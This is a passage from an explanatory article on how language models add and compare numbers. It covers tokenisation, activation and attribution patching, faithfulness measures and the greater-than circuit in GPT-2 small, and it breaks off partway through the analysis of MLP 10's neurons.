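# How language models add and compare numbers: clean algorithms or many narrow rules

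## What it means to ask how a model calculates

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Nobody programs arithmetic into it, yet a model of moderate size will continue "226 - 68 =" with 158. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, want to know how the network gets from the prompt to the answer. Arithmetic is a good test case because the right answer is never in dispute and changing one number makes a new example.

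*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses "226 - 68 =" as its running example. A model could get the correct answer, 158, by memorising it, by following a general procedure, or by doing something in between, so the output alone doesn't show which method it used.

### Three ways to arrive at 158

If the model has memorised the answer, training has left it with something like a table entry that links "226 - 68" to "158" but doesn't help with "227 - 68". Memorising every answer is conceivable when the numbers are small. If both operands (the numbers that go into the calculation) are between 0 and 300, there are only 90,601 possible pairs for each operator, while Llama3-8B, the Meta model that Nikankin and colleagues study most closely, has eight billion parameters.

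An algorithm, by contrast, is one procedure that treats every input the same way and produces definite intermediate quantities. School subtraction is an example. To calculate 226 − 68, you start with the ones column. Six is less than eight, so you borrow ten and write 8. The tens column is now one minus six, so you borrow again and write 5. The hundreds column has 1 left, so the answer is 158. The borrows are the intermediate quantities, and the same steps work for any pair of numbers of any length.

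A heuristic is a narrow rule that connects a simple numerical pattern with a set of plausible answers. One rule might favour the numbers from 150 to 180 when a rough estimate puts the difference in that range. Another might favour answers that end in 8 when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8. Together those rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and a further rule that favours 130 to 160 singles out 158. No single rule determines the answer, and no step resembles a borrow. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic in roughly this way, with a "bag of heuristics".

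These explanations overlap. A model memorises a heuristic too, but the heuristic covers a whole range of sums. School subtraction also relies on memory, since a child has to learn the differences between single digits by heart. It is an algorithm because one procedure organises those memorised facts.

A general procedure should work on numbers that never appeared in training, while a collection of narrow rules may fail on them. A diagram of how the parts involved in the calculation connect may not show which one the model uses.

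Testing a model on more sums gives limited evidence of how it adds, because any finite record of correct sums fits the rule of addition and also fits other rules that give different answers on sums nobody has tried yet. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) takes its title from this puzzle, which comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. In the paper's experiments, a small Llama model could acquire internal number representations well suited to base-10 addition, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. That failure is ambiguous because, as the paper points out, longer numbers test both whether a model can represent a long numeral and whether it can apply the procedure to it.

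### How numbers enter the model

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and the model works on those rather than on individual letters. The model's input for a number therefore depends on how the tokeniser splits that number.

Many older models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a body of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Because the merges depend on frequency and not arithmetic, 710 may have its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary while 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). GPT-2, the older OpenAI model used in much of the early work on circuits, is also inconsistent, with 819 single-token numbers between 0 and 999, according to a table in *Convergent Evolution* (2026). This limited which years Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023)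 could use as test numbers in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into 17 and 32 but keeps 1700 whole, so they had to leave out the round centuries and every other year common enough to have its own token.

Newer tokenisers split numbers more regularly, but not all in the same way. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, as *IGC* (2025) describes. For example, 1732 becomes 17 and 32 in GPT-2, 173 and 2 in Llama-3, and 1, 7, 3 and 2 in Qwen2.5.

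To answer "226 - 68 =", Llama-3 has to produce 158 as a single token, whereas Qwen2.5 first has to produce only the "1". Experiments have to allow for this difference. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. They used only pairs of two-digit numbers with different leading digits, so that the first token of the answer would show which number the model had picked.

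Tokenisation also affects which procedures a model can easily learn. School subtraction works on separate digits, but a model that receives 226 as a single token has no separate digits in its input. It would have to learn from the training text that this token ends in 6. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit their own result, since all the models they examined combine digits into larger tokens, and a model with one token per digit might work differently.

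Singh and Strouse show how large the effect on accuracy can be, at least in models from 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, which its tokeniser splits into groups of three from the left, so that 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0. Adding commas makes it split them from the right instead (8, 302, 080), and this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well, so the position of the splits mattered more than the familiarity of commas. Without separators, the model did worst when the answer was longer than either operand, getting 8.25% of those additions right. In nearly all the rest, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The extra length pushes that fourth digit out of the answer's first token and into the next.

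An error this regular is evidence against the model loosely matching similar sums from training. The authors take it as a sign of some underlying algorithm, but a fixed set of narrow rules would also go wrong in the same place every time, so the error pattern doesn't show which of the two the model uses.

### The parts that do the work

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of them that circuit researchers use. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running sum at a token's position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added there,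 and a layer can affect later layers only through this sum.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to it at a later one. The MLP processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 12 layers, each with one MLP and 12 heads, so it has 144 heads in total.

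This division between attention heads and MLPs constrains any explanation of how a model calculates "226 - 68 =". The model predicts the answer at the equals sign, the last position, but the operands are at earlier positions. Some attention heads must therefore bring information about 226 and 68 forward before any MLP at the equals sign can combine them.

Inside an MLP are the neurons, 3,072 of them in each MLP of GPT-2 small. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading them that later work on arithmetic adopts. Each neuron n has two vectors, a key kₙ and a value vₙ, and training fixes both. If x is the residual stream at the current position, then, leaving out constant terms,

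aₙ = f(x · kₙ)

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The product x · kₙ measures how well the input matches the neuron's key, and the function f typically lets strong matches through and suppresses the rest. The result, aₙ, is the neuron's activation, which scales the value vector before it is added to the residual stream. (Llama-3 computes the activation as a product of two such matches, but the second line stays the same.) A neuron thus detects a pattern and adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and the input determines only the multiple.

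Geva and colleagues tested both halves of this picture on a 16-layer model. For the keys, they sampled 160 neurons and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to fragments that end partway through a time range, such as "from 11:00 am to". The evidence for the values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value vector's top token matched the word that actually followed the neuron's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. In the lower layers, the match was close to zero. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons per layer, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction, which comes from the sum of their value vectors, was not the top prediction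 of any single neuron.

Nikankin and colleagues apply the idea to numbers. They hypothesise that a key can represent a numerical pattern, such as both operands being odd, and that the matching value makes number tokens that are plausible answers for that pattern more likely.

Researchers use the logit lens to see which tokens a vector inside the model favours. After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from inside the model, such as the residual stream halfway up, the output of one head, or the value vector of one neuron. For a neuron in Llama-3, this gives a score for each number from 0 to 999, which a researcher can plot to see whether, say, the scores for 150 to 180 stand out. The method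 makes sense because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so apart from a rescaling step, each component's direct contribution to the logits is its own output times the matrix.

The lens assumes that the vector is already in a form the output matrix can decode. Early in the network it often isn't, and the result looks like noise. Geva and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the poor match they found in lower layers. A vector that looks like noise through the lens may still matter a good deal if a later layer uses it.

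### Answers in one step

A language model produces one token with each pass through all its layers. The experiments on addition and comparison cover what happens in a single pass, with short prompts and no written working. Nikankin and colleagues use prompts of exactly four tokens (number, operator, number, equals sign) with operands up to 300, and they drop any sum whose result does not fit in one token. The single-token limit is 1,000 for Llama-3 and 520 for two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

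A model that writes out its working calculates differently from one that answers in a single step, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) finds that when small models solve word problems this way, the final answer is largely a copy of the number at a particular place in the written steps. A model with a calculator differs even more. *IGC* builds one into Llama 3.1 8B so that the network doesn't have to do the calculation itself. Findings about one-step answers don't directly describe either case, although a model that writes "226 - 68 = 158" as a line of its working still has to produce the 158 itself.

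### From a wiring diagram to a procedure

Most of a model's components probably have little to do with subtraction. A circuit is a subset of the components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces the model's behaviour on one task. Hanna and colleagues also require a circuit to be minimal, containing only what the task needs. Researchers test whether a circuit produces the behaviour by swapping or blanking out internal signals and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.

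A circuit that passes such tests shows where the calculation happens. To explain what is still missing, Hindupur and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. The computational level describes the task, here finding the difference between two numbers. The algorithmic level describes the quantities involved and what happens to them, such as digits and borrows, or the contributions of many small rules. The implementation level describes the parts that carry this out. They observe that circuit research has mostly worked at the implementation level.

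Hanna and colleagues found a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to favour later years when it predicts the end year of a war from its start year. Attention heads pass the start year to a few late MLPs, which raise the scores of the years that follow it. The researchers still did not know whether the MLPs compared the numbers or looked up a memorised list of later years for each start year, because the wiring would be the same in both cases.

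## Choosing the numbers to contrast and patching them in

Researchers find circuits like the one in GPT-2 small with a fairly standard procedure. They choose a type of prompt that the model answers well, such as "36 + 59 =", and make a corrupted version, usually by changing a number. They run the model on one prompt while copying in a component's output from the other, and measure how much the answer changes. After trying this on every component, they keep the ones that affect the answer and test whether those can do the task without the rest of the model.

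### Prompts the model gets right

Looking for an addition circuit makes little sense in a model that can't add. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, tested several models on addition and subtraction with one- and two-digit numbers. Llama-3.1 8B got 96% of the additions and 88% of the subtractions right, while GPT-2 small got 0% and 10%.

Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per operator to find their circuit and another 100 to test it, all of which the model already completed correctly. They left worked examples out of the prompts so that the circuit would not include components that read those examples.

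Keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly reduces noise, but the resulting circuit describes only the model's successes. If a rule inside the model helps with most sums and causes errors on a few, the filtered prompts show only the sums where it helps. The filter can also narrow the range of answers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, wanted 200 correctly solved prompts per operator with answers as varied as possible. For division written in symbols, they found only about 96 different answers, and they treat their division results with caution.

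### Activation patching

In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out, activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "36 + 59 =", and save the output of every attention head and MLP.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "36 + 51 =", and record its scores for the possible answers.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved output from the clean run.

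If the third run leans towards 95 rather than 87, the component carried information that differs between the two prompts. The method misses even an essential component if its output is the same on both prompts, because swapping that output changes nothing.

Activations can also be patched the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call clean-to-corrupted patching denoising and the reverse noising, and warn that the two aren't symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

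This matters for addition because the sum depends on both operands. Suppose the clean prompt is "36 + 59 =", the corrupted prompt is "21 + 17 =", and one attention head carries the first operand. Restoring that head's clean output in the corrupted run gives the model 36 + 17, so its answer should move towards 53, and a researcher who watches only the score for 95 will miss the head. Noising the same head in the clean run gives the model 21 + 59, which lowers the score for 95 and reveals the head.

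Noising can understate a head's importance when other heads can do the same job. If two heads both carry the 36, corrupting one may leave the answer intact. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head was still detectable but looked much less important than it was.

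Denoising overstates the role of late components. The saved output of a late MLP comes from a run in which everything before it was clean, so restoring that one output may restore the answer 95 even if earlier layers did the addition.

### Which number to change

Because patching traces only the difference between two prompts, the choice of corrupted number decides what an experiment can find. Take "36 + 59 =" as the clean prompt, and noise it from each of these:

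| Corrupted prompt | Its answer | What differs | Should show up | Should not show up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 + 54 = | 95 | Both operands, and the carry | Components that carry an operand or the carry | Components that hold only the sum or read the plus sign |
| 36 + 51 = | 87 | Last digit of the second operand, the carry, the sum | Components that use that digit, the carry or the sum | Components that carry only the 36 or read the plus sign |
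| 36 − 59 = | −23 | The operation, and so the answer | Components that read the operator or produce the answer | Components that only carry operands |

The prompts "36 + 59 =" and "41 + 54 =" have the same sum, so a component that holds only the sum has the same output on both, and patching it doesn't change the answer. Patching a component that carries the first operand from "41 + 54 =" into "36 + 59 =" makes the model add 41 and 59, which changes the answer from 95 to 100. Patching one that carries the second operand makes the model add 36 and 54, which changes the answer to 90. The contrast therefore separates components that handle the operands from those that handle only the finished sum.

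The clean sum has a carry (6 + 9 = 15) and the corrupted one doesn't (1 + 4 = 5), so patching would also pick out a component that tracked the carry. The prompt "37 + 58 =" avoids this problem because it keeps the sum and the carry and changes only the last digits of the operands.

Changing "36 + 59 =" to "36 + 51 =" changes the second operand, and with it the carry and the last digit of the answer, so a drop in the score for 95 doesn't show which of these a patched component holds. The particular wrong answer is more informative. If the component holds the second operand, the answer should become 87. If it holds only the carry, the model should lose the extra ten and answer 85. If it holds only the last digit of the answer, the result should be 97. Patching from "36 + 58 =" also helps, because that prompt changes the last digit but keeps the carry. Components that matter for 51 but not for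 58 are candidates for handling the carry.

To test for a carry, Mueller and colleagues ran a model on "17 + 25 =" and replaced the internal features thought to hold the carry with those from a run on "30 + 47 =", which has no carry. If the features do hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method for finding such features produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases at its best layer. This is some support for a separate carry signal, but the rate should be higher if the model uses a clean school-style algorithm.

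Llama-3 reads 59 and 51 as whole tokens, so a head that copies the entire second operand will show up in the patching results even though only one digit of the operand changed.

Changing the operator seems to be the simplest contrast, and it works for addition and subtraction if the larger number comes first, since 59 + 36 is 95 and 59 − 36 is 23. The answer to "36 − 59 =" is negative, so the model would normally begin with a minus sign, and the comparison would mix up the choice of operation with the choice to write a sign. Multiplication gives 2,124 in either order, which is too long for one token.

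Nikankin and colleagues instead chose their corrupted prompts at random, pairing "226 − 68 =" with, for example, "21 + 17 =". Both operands, the operator and the answer change, so this contrast detects almost everything specific to the calculation but doesn't show which part does what. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit. Hanna and colleagues used a contrast between the two, always changing the last two digits of the start year to 01.

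The choice of corruption can change which components patching finds, as Zhang and Nanda showed on a language task. GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier work had identified three main heads that copy the answer. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this sensitivity to separate the letter of a multiple-choice answer from its content, with one corruption that changes the letter and another that changes the content.

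Instead of replacing the number, one can add random noise to its token's vector. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a replacement is available, because the noise can push the model into states that never occur in normal use and disrupt mechanisms unrelated to the number.

### Path patching and mean ablation

Patching a component's output changes what every later component receives. If corrupting MLP 10 in GPT-2 small lowers the right answer's score, MLP 10 may affect the answer directly, or it may produce information that MLP 11 uses.

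Path patching separates those routes. To test the direct one, the researcher computes MLP 10's output on the corrupted prompt and passes it only to the final output matrix, while layer 11 still receives the clean version. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can subtract a component's clean output and add its corrupted output in the input to a single later component. Hanna and colleagues used this method to work backwards, testing first each component's direct route to the logits, then the routes through the MLPs that mattered, and so on towards the input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives the general formalism.

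Researchers can use path patching to show that a head influences the answer through a particular MLP. To identify what information travels along that route, they still need a well-chosen contrast.

Mean ablation doesn't require a corrupted prompt. The researcher averages a component's output over many arithmetic prompts, separately at each token position, and substitutes that average for the real output on "36 + 59 =". The average keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a number should come next, and removes whatever is specific to 36 and 59. If the score for 95 falls, the component held something about this problem that the model needed. The test doesn't show whether that was an operand, the carry or the sum.

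Averaging also requires matching token positions across prompts. Naganna and colleagues compared symbols, word problems and Python code, which differ in length, so they counted positions backwards from the final token. They computed the averages from operand pairs that they didn't use for testing.

A component's average output over hundreds of sums may not resemble its output on any one of them. As Mueller and colleagues point out, activation patching avoids this problem because it inserts only values that the component actually takes on some prompt. Replacing outputs with zeros has the same problem as averaging and is usually worse, since zero has no special meaning in the model.

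### Measuring the change

For the pair "36 + 59 =" and "36 + 51 =", the usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of 95 minus the logit of 87. Components that raise the logits of all numbers equally don't affect this difference, and the direct effects of the others are roughly additive. Zhang and Nanda rescale the difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

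Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer, because if corruption has already pushed the probability of 95 close to zero, such a component can't lower it much further.

Nikankin and colleagues did use probabilities, but measured proportional changes. With r for the clean answer, r′ for the corrupted one, P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it, their measure is

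E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 95 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 87 from 0.001 to 0.011. The first term, for 87, is 10 and the second, for 95, is 1, so E is 5.5. Most of the effect comes from a rise of one percentage point in the probability of 87, which the model is still very unlikely to output.

The logit difference can also be misleading in a denoising run. The model starts out confident in 87, so a patch that only damages the model can lower the logit of 87 and look like a recovery of 95. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking each answer's score separately.

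The answer expected after patching sometimes differs from the clean answer. In the larger-number task that Hindupur and colleagues used, a clean pair might be 83 and 52, and its corrupted pair 27 and 52. Patching clean states into the corrupted run made the model name the smaller number, 27 in this example. The patch had transferred the position of the larger number but not the number. The researchers therefore scored 27 against 52, so a patch that only restored 83 couldn't raise the score.

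Answers with several tokens cause another problem, because most studies score only the first token. In a model that writes digit by digit, 95 and 94 both begin with 9, so replacing 59 with 58 makes no difference to the measured token. Replacing 59 with 51 changes the first digit from 9 to 8, but only because there is no longer a carry. This pair is therefore a better test of the carry in such a model than in Llama-3. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen models out of their comparison of arithmetic circuits because those models split numbers into digits. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) includes such models and scores the first token.

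### Estimating thousands of patches at once

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and patching each one means a separate run for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to connections, a version known as edge attribution patching or EAP. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how a small change anywhere in the network would alter the output. If z is what a component sends along a connection on the clean prompt, z′ is what it sends on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the score at the receiving end, then

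change in score ≈ (z′ − z) · g

Attribution patching treats the score as a straight line, which goes wrong when the score levels off. Suppose the score equals a signal x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. If x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching in the corrupted value lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

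Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced the problem with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient for each blend and uses the average. They found that five blends were enough in practice. In the toy case, the five gradients are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2, so the estimate becomes −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. That is still too small, but the connection no longer looks irrelevant. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, including comparing years, the circuits from EAP-IG preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain EAP.

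On arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues saw little difference between circuits found by patching in values from corrupted prompts and circuits found with mean ablation. They measured how much the behaviour of circuits of many sizes differed from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect score. Using corrupted prompts, EAP-IG scored 0.00 and EAP scored 0.01. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.07, and random circuits scored 0.75. The test also patched in values from corrupted prompts, which favoured circuits found that way.

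The estimates can still be misleading, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. Naganna and colleagues used attribution patching only to shortlist neurons. From the roughly 14,000 neurons in each late layer of Llama-3-8B, they took the 2,000 with the highest estimates, ran the actual patch on each, and kept the best 200.

### Assembling the circuit and testing it

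Researchers turn a ranking of connections into a circuit by choosing a cutoff. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov aimed to keep 1–2% of the connections and at least 85% of the model's performance, and removed any component left without an input or an output. Even exact patching scores don't guarantee a good selection, because they measure connections one at a time, while testing the circuit removes thousands together.

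For the test, Nikankin and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

Their score is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The full model always gets 1.00, since they kept only prompts that it answers correctly. If the circuit gets 0.97 and the model with every component ablated gets 0.20, faithfulness is (0.97 − 0.20) / (1.00 − 0.20) = 0.77 / 0.80, or about 0.96. The score doesn't measure accuracy, since 0.97 on one prompt means that another token has a higher logit than the correct answer, and the circuit alone would get that sum wrong.

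Faithfulness depends heavily on the baseline. If the fully ablated model had scored 0.90, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.70. Many studies patch in corrupted values instead of averages, so their baseline is the score on the corrupted prompt. Kisako and colleagues warn that a small gap between clean and corrupted scores can inflate the ratio, which can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48. A circuit can beat the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

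A faithfulness score therefore depends on the prompts, the measure and how the rest of the model is removed (ablated). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often change the score significantly.

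## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, completes the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. GPT-2 small can't add, but it does well at this comparison. It is also small enough for researchers to test each head, MLP and individual neuron. Most earlier work on how models calculate internally had used toy models trained only on arithmetic, whereas GPT-2 learned to compare numbers from ordinary text.

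### The task and its two measures

The prompts follow the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", with 120 nouns such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". The prompt supplies the century, so the model answers with a single two-digit token. The researchers used only years that GPT-2's tokeniser splits in two, since a model trained with 1700 as a single token would not learn from that year to predict 00 after 17. They also dropped the first and last such year of each century, so that every prompt would have at least one right and one wrong answer. This left 768 years between 1000 and 1899, with the last two digits ranging from 02 to 98.

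Many answers are correct, so a logit difference between two numbers wouldn't capture the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues used two other measures. With p₃₃ for the probability of the token 33, and so on, the measures for a start year of 1732 are

probability difference = (p₃₃ + p₃₄ + … + p₉₉) − (p₀₀ + p₀₁ + … + p₃₂)

cutoff sharpness = p₃₃ − p₃₁

Both can range from −100% to 100%. The start year counts as a wrong answer, although a war can begin and end in the same year.

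Over 10,000 prompts, the probability difference averaged 81.7%, so the model put between 82% and 91% of its probability on later years on average. In a separate check, its top answer was always a valid year, and 98.6% of its top five answers were valid.

A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect probability difference without reading the start year, and cutoff sharpness guards against this. GPT-2's cutoff sharpness averaged 6.0%. This is small because the model spreads its probability over many years. If it divided 90% evenly among the 15 years after the start, each would get 6%. Sharpness varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of 7.2%.

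The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year. Hanna and colleagues attribute this to the training text, from which GPT-2 may have learned how long wars and dynasties usually last. The output therefore combines number comparison with some knowledge of history, and a circuit for the task may contain both.

### Why the corrupted year ends in 01

Each corrupted prompt is the real prompt with the start year's last two digits replaced by 01, so 1732 becomes 1701. A component that receives the corrupted prompt still works as usual, but it now favours years ending in anything later than 01. That includes almost every two-digit ending, and many of those years are too early for the real prompt.

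A random replacement would work less well than 01. If the corrupted year were 1780, for example, a component that received it would favour years after 80. Those years are also later than 32, so the probability difference might not fall even if the component were essential. With 01, the error always shifts probability towards years that are too early, which lowers the probability difference.

The contrast is weak for early start years, because a prompt with 1703 hardly differs from one with 1701. The change also affects only the last two digits, so it can't reveal components that handle the century or recognise that the sentence is about a span of years.

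### Working backwards from the answer

The search began at the logits. Hanna and colleagues took each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn and patched its direct route to the logits at the final position, using 490 prompts. The components that mattered most were MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11, along with one attention head, a9.h1. (The name means head 1 in layer 9. Both counts start at zero, so MLP 11 is in the last layer.)

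These MLPs act at the end of the sentence and can't read the start year directly from its earlier position, so other components have to bring it to them. To find those components, the researchers patched routes that pass through each MLP, starting with the last. MLP 11 depended mostly on MLPs 8 to 10. MLP 10 can affect the answer directly or through MLP 11, so they patched both routes together and found that it depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and on head a9.h1. MLP 8 depended on six heads in layers 5 to 8, which completed the main circuit of four MLPs and seven heads.

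All seven heads attend from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the start year. When the logit lens is applied to their output, the highest-scoring token in GPT-2's whole vocabulary is those same two digits, which are 32 for the prompt about 1732. Since 32 would be a wrong answer, the heads seem to supply the start year and the MLPs seem to do the comparison.

The logit lens shows that the outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years after the start year, whatever it is. MLP 11's output favours roughly the next 50 years, which may be how the model limits an event's length. MLP 8's output follows the start year but has no cutoff between earlier and later years. To see how MLP 8 contributes, Hanna and colleagues patched its direct route to the logits separately from its routes through later MLPs, and did the same for MLPs 9 and 10.

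| MLP | Depends mostly on | Drop in performance, direct route patched | Drop, routes through later MLPs patched | What its output favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Six heads in layers 5 to 8 | 14% | 39% | Follows the start year, no cutoff |
| 9 | MLP 8 and head a9.h1 | 28% | 32% | Later years |
| 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 | 56% | 16% | Later years |
| 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 | Not given | No later MLP | About the next 50 years |

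MLP 8 mainly prepares the input for later MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly affects the answer directly. Hanna and colleagues conclude that MLPs 9, 10 and 11 compute greater-than together, in steps.

They also traced the circuit back to the input. Queries and keys determine where an attention head attends, and values determine what it copies from there. Patching the heads' values with those from 01 prompts destroyed the circuit's performance, while patching their queries and keys reduced it by only 15%. That smaller loss occurs because the heads attend less strongly to the start year when it is 01. The values came mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, all at the position of the start year. The early layers process the start year at its own position, the seven heads carry the result to the end of the sentence, and the late MLPs turn it into a preference for later years.

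### Testing the circuit

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Hanna and colleagues let the real prompt affect the answer only through the circuit's connections and fed the 01 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which the paper gives as 89.5% of the full model's score, though the rounded scores give 89.0%. This ratio doesn't subtract the score of a fully corrupted model, so it isn't directly comparable with the faithfulness formula that Nikankin and colleagues use. Cutoff sharpness was 8%, compared with 6.0% for the full model. The longer version of the circuit, traced back to the input, had a probability difference of 71.5%.

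In the reverse test, they ran the circuit on the 01 prompt and the rest of the model on the real one. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on years up to the start year than on later years. The components outside the circuit received the correct start year but couldn't compensate for the circuit's error.

The researchers also tested other circuits of similar size and location. A circuit performed very poorly if it shared none of the original's heads or none of its MLPs. If it kept at least one complete path from the input through the heads and MLPs to the logits, each additional shared component improved the score, and MLPs helped the most.

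Later work has confirmed the main outline. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traced contributions backwards through GPT-2 on 100 of these prompts, without patching, and ranked the inputs to each component. Excluding layer 0, which contributes heavily to every later layer on any prompt, MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9. At least one of the six heads that Hanna and colleagues had identified ranked near the top of the 60 inputs to MLP 8, but the individual heads varied widely, with a5.h5 second and a8.h8 31st. These ranks measure how much a component contributes, which can differ from how much the answer would change without it.

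The circuit is also larger than it needs to be. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues could remove about half of its connections without making it less faithful, so it doesn't meet Hanna and colleagues' requirement that a circuit be minimal. The original circuit was nevertheless significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Developers of automated search methods still use it as a reference, for example in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024).

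### Inside MLP 10

MLP 10 has the largest measured direct effect, so Hanna and colleagues examined its neurons. They patched the direct path from each of its 3,072 neurons to the logits, using activations from the 01 prompt. Most had almost no effect on the answer. They then used the logit lens to see which end years' logits each important neuron raises or lowers for each start year.

No single neuron computed greater-than, and none could have. The start year affects only how much of its fixed vector a neuron adds. For start year s and possible answer y, the neuron's contribution to the logit of y is therefore

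contribution = a(s) × w(y)

where a(s) is the neuron's activation and w(y) is the score that the logit lens gives y for the neuron's fixed vector.

A hypothetical neuron that makes every year from 60 to 99 more likely and every year from 00 to 59 less likely would be ideal for a start year of 59. With a start year of 32, it would wrongly lower the probability of the years from 33 to 59, and with a start year of 80, it would wrongly raise the probability of the years from 60 to 80. The neuron's effect can be stronger or weaker, but its cutoff stays at 59, and comparing numbers requires a cutoff that moves with the start year.

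The summed contributions of several neurons can have a cutoff that moves with the start year, because different start years can activate different neurons. When Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important neurons, they got a rough version of greater-than. The top 100 gave a better approximation and the top 200 an even better one, with a visible rise between each start year and the year after it.

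Simple algebra shows why the cutoff sharpens as neurons are added. The greater-than rule can be written as a table with a row for each start year and a column for each answer, with a 1 where the answer is later and a 0 elsewhere. One neuron can only produce a table whose rows are all multiples of the same row. In the full greater-than table, none of the 97 rows can be made by combining the others, so an exact copy would take almost as many neurons as there are start years, though a blurred copy takes far fewer.

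The ten neurons don't look like ten copies of the same comparison:

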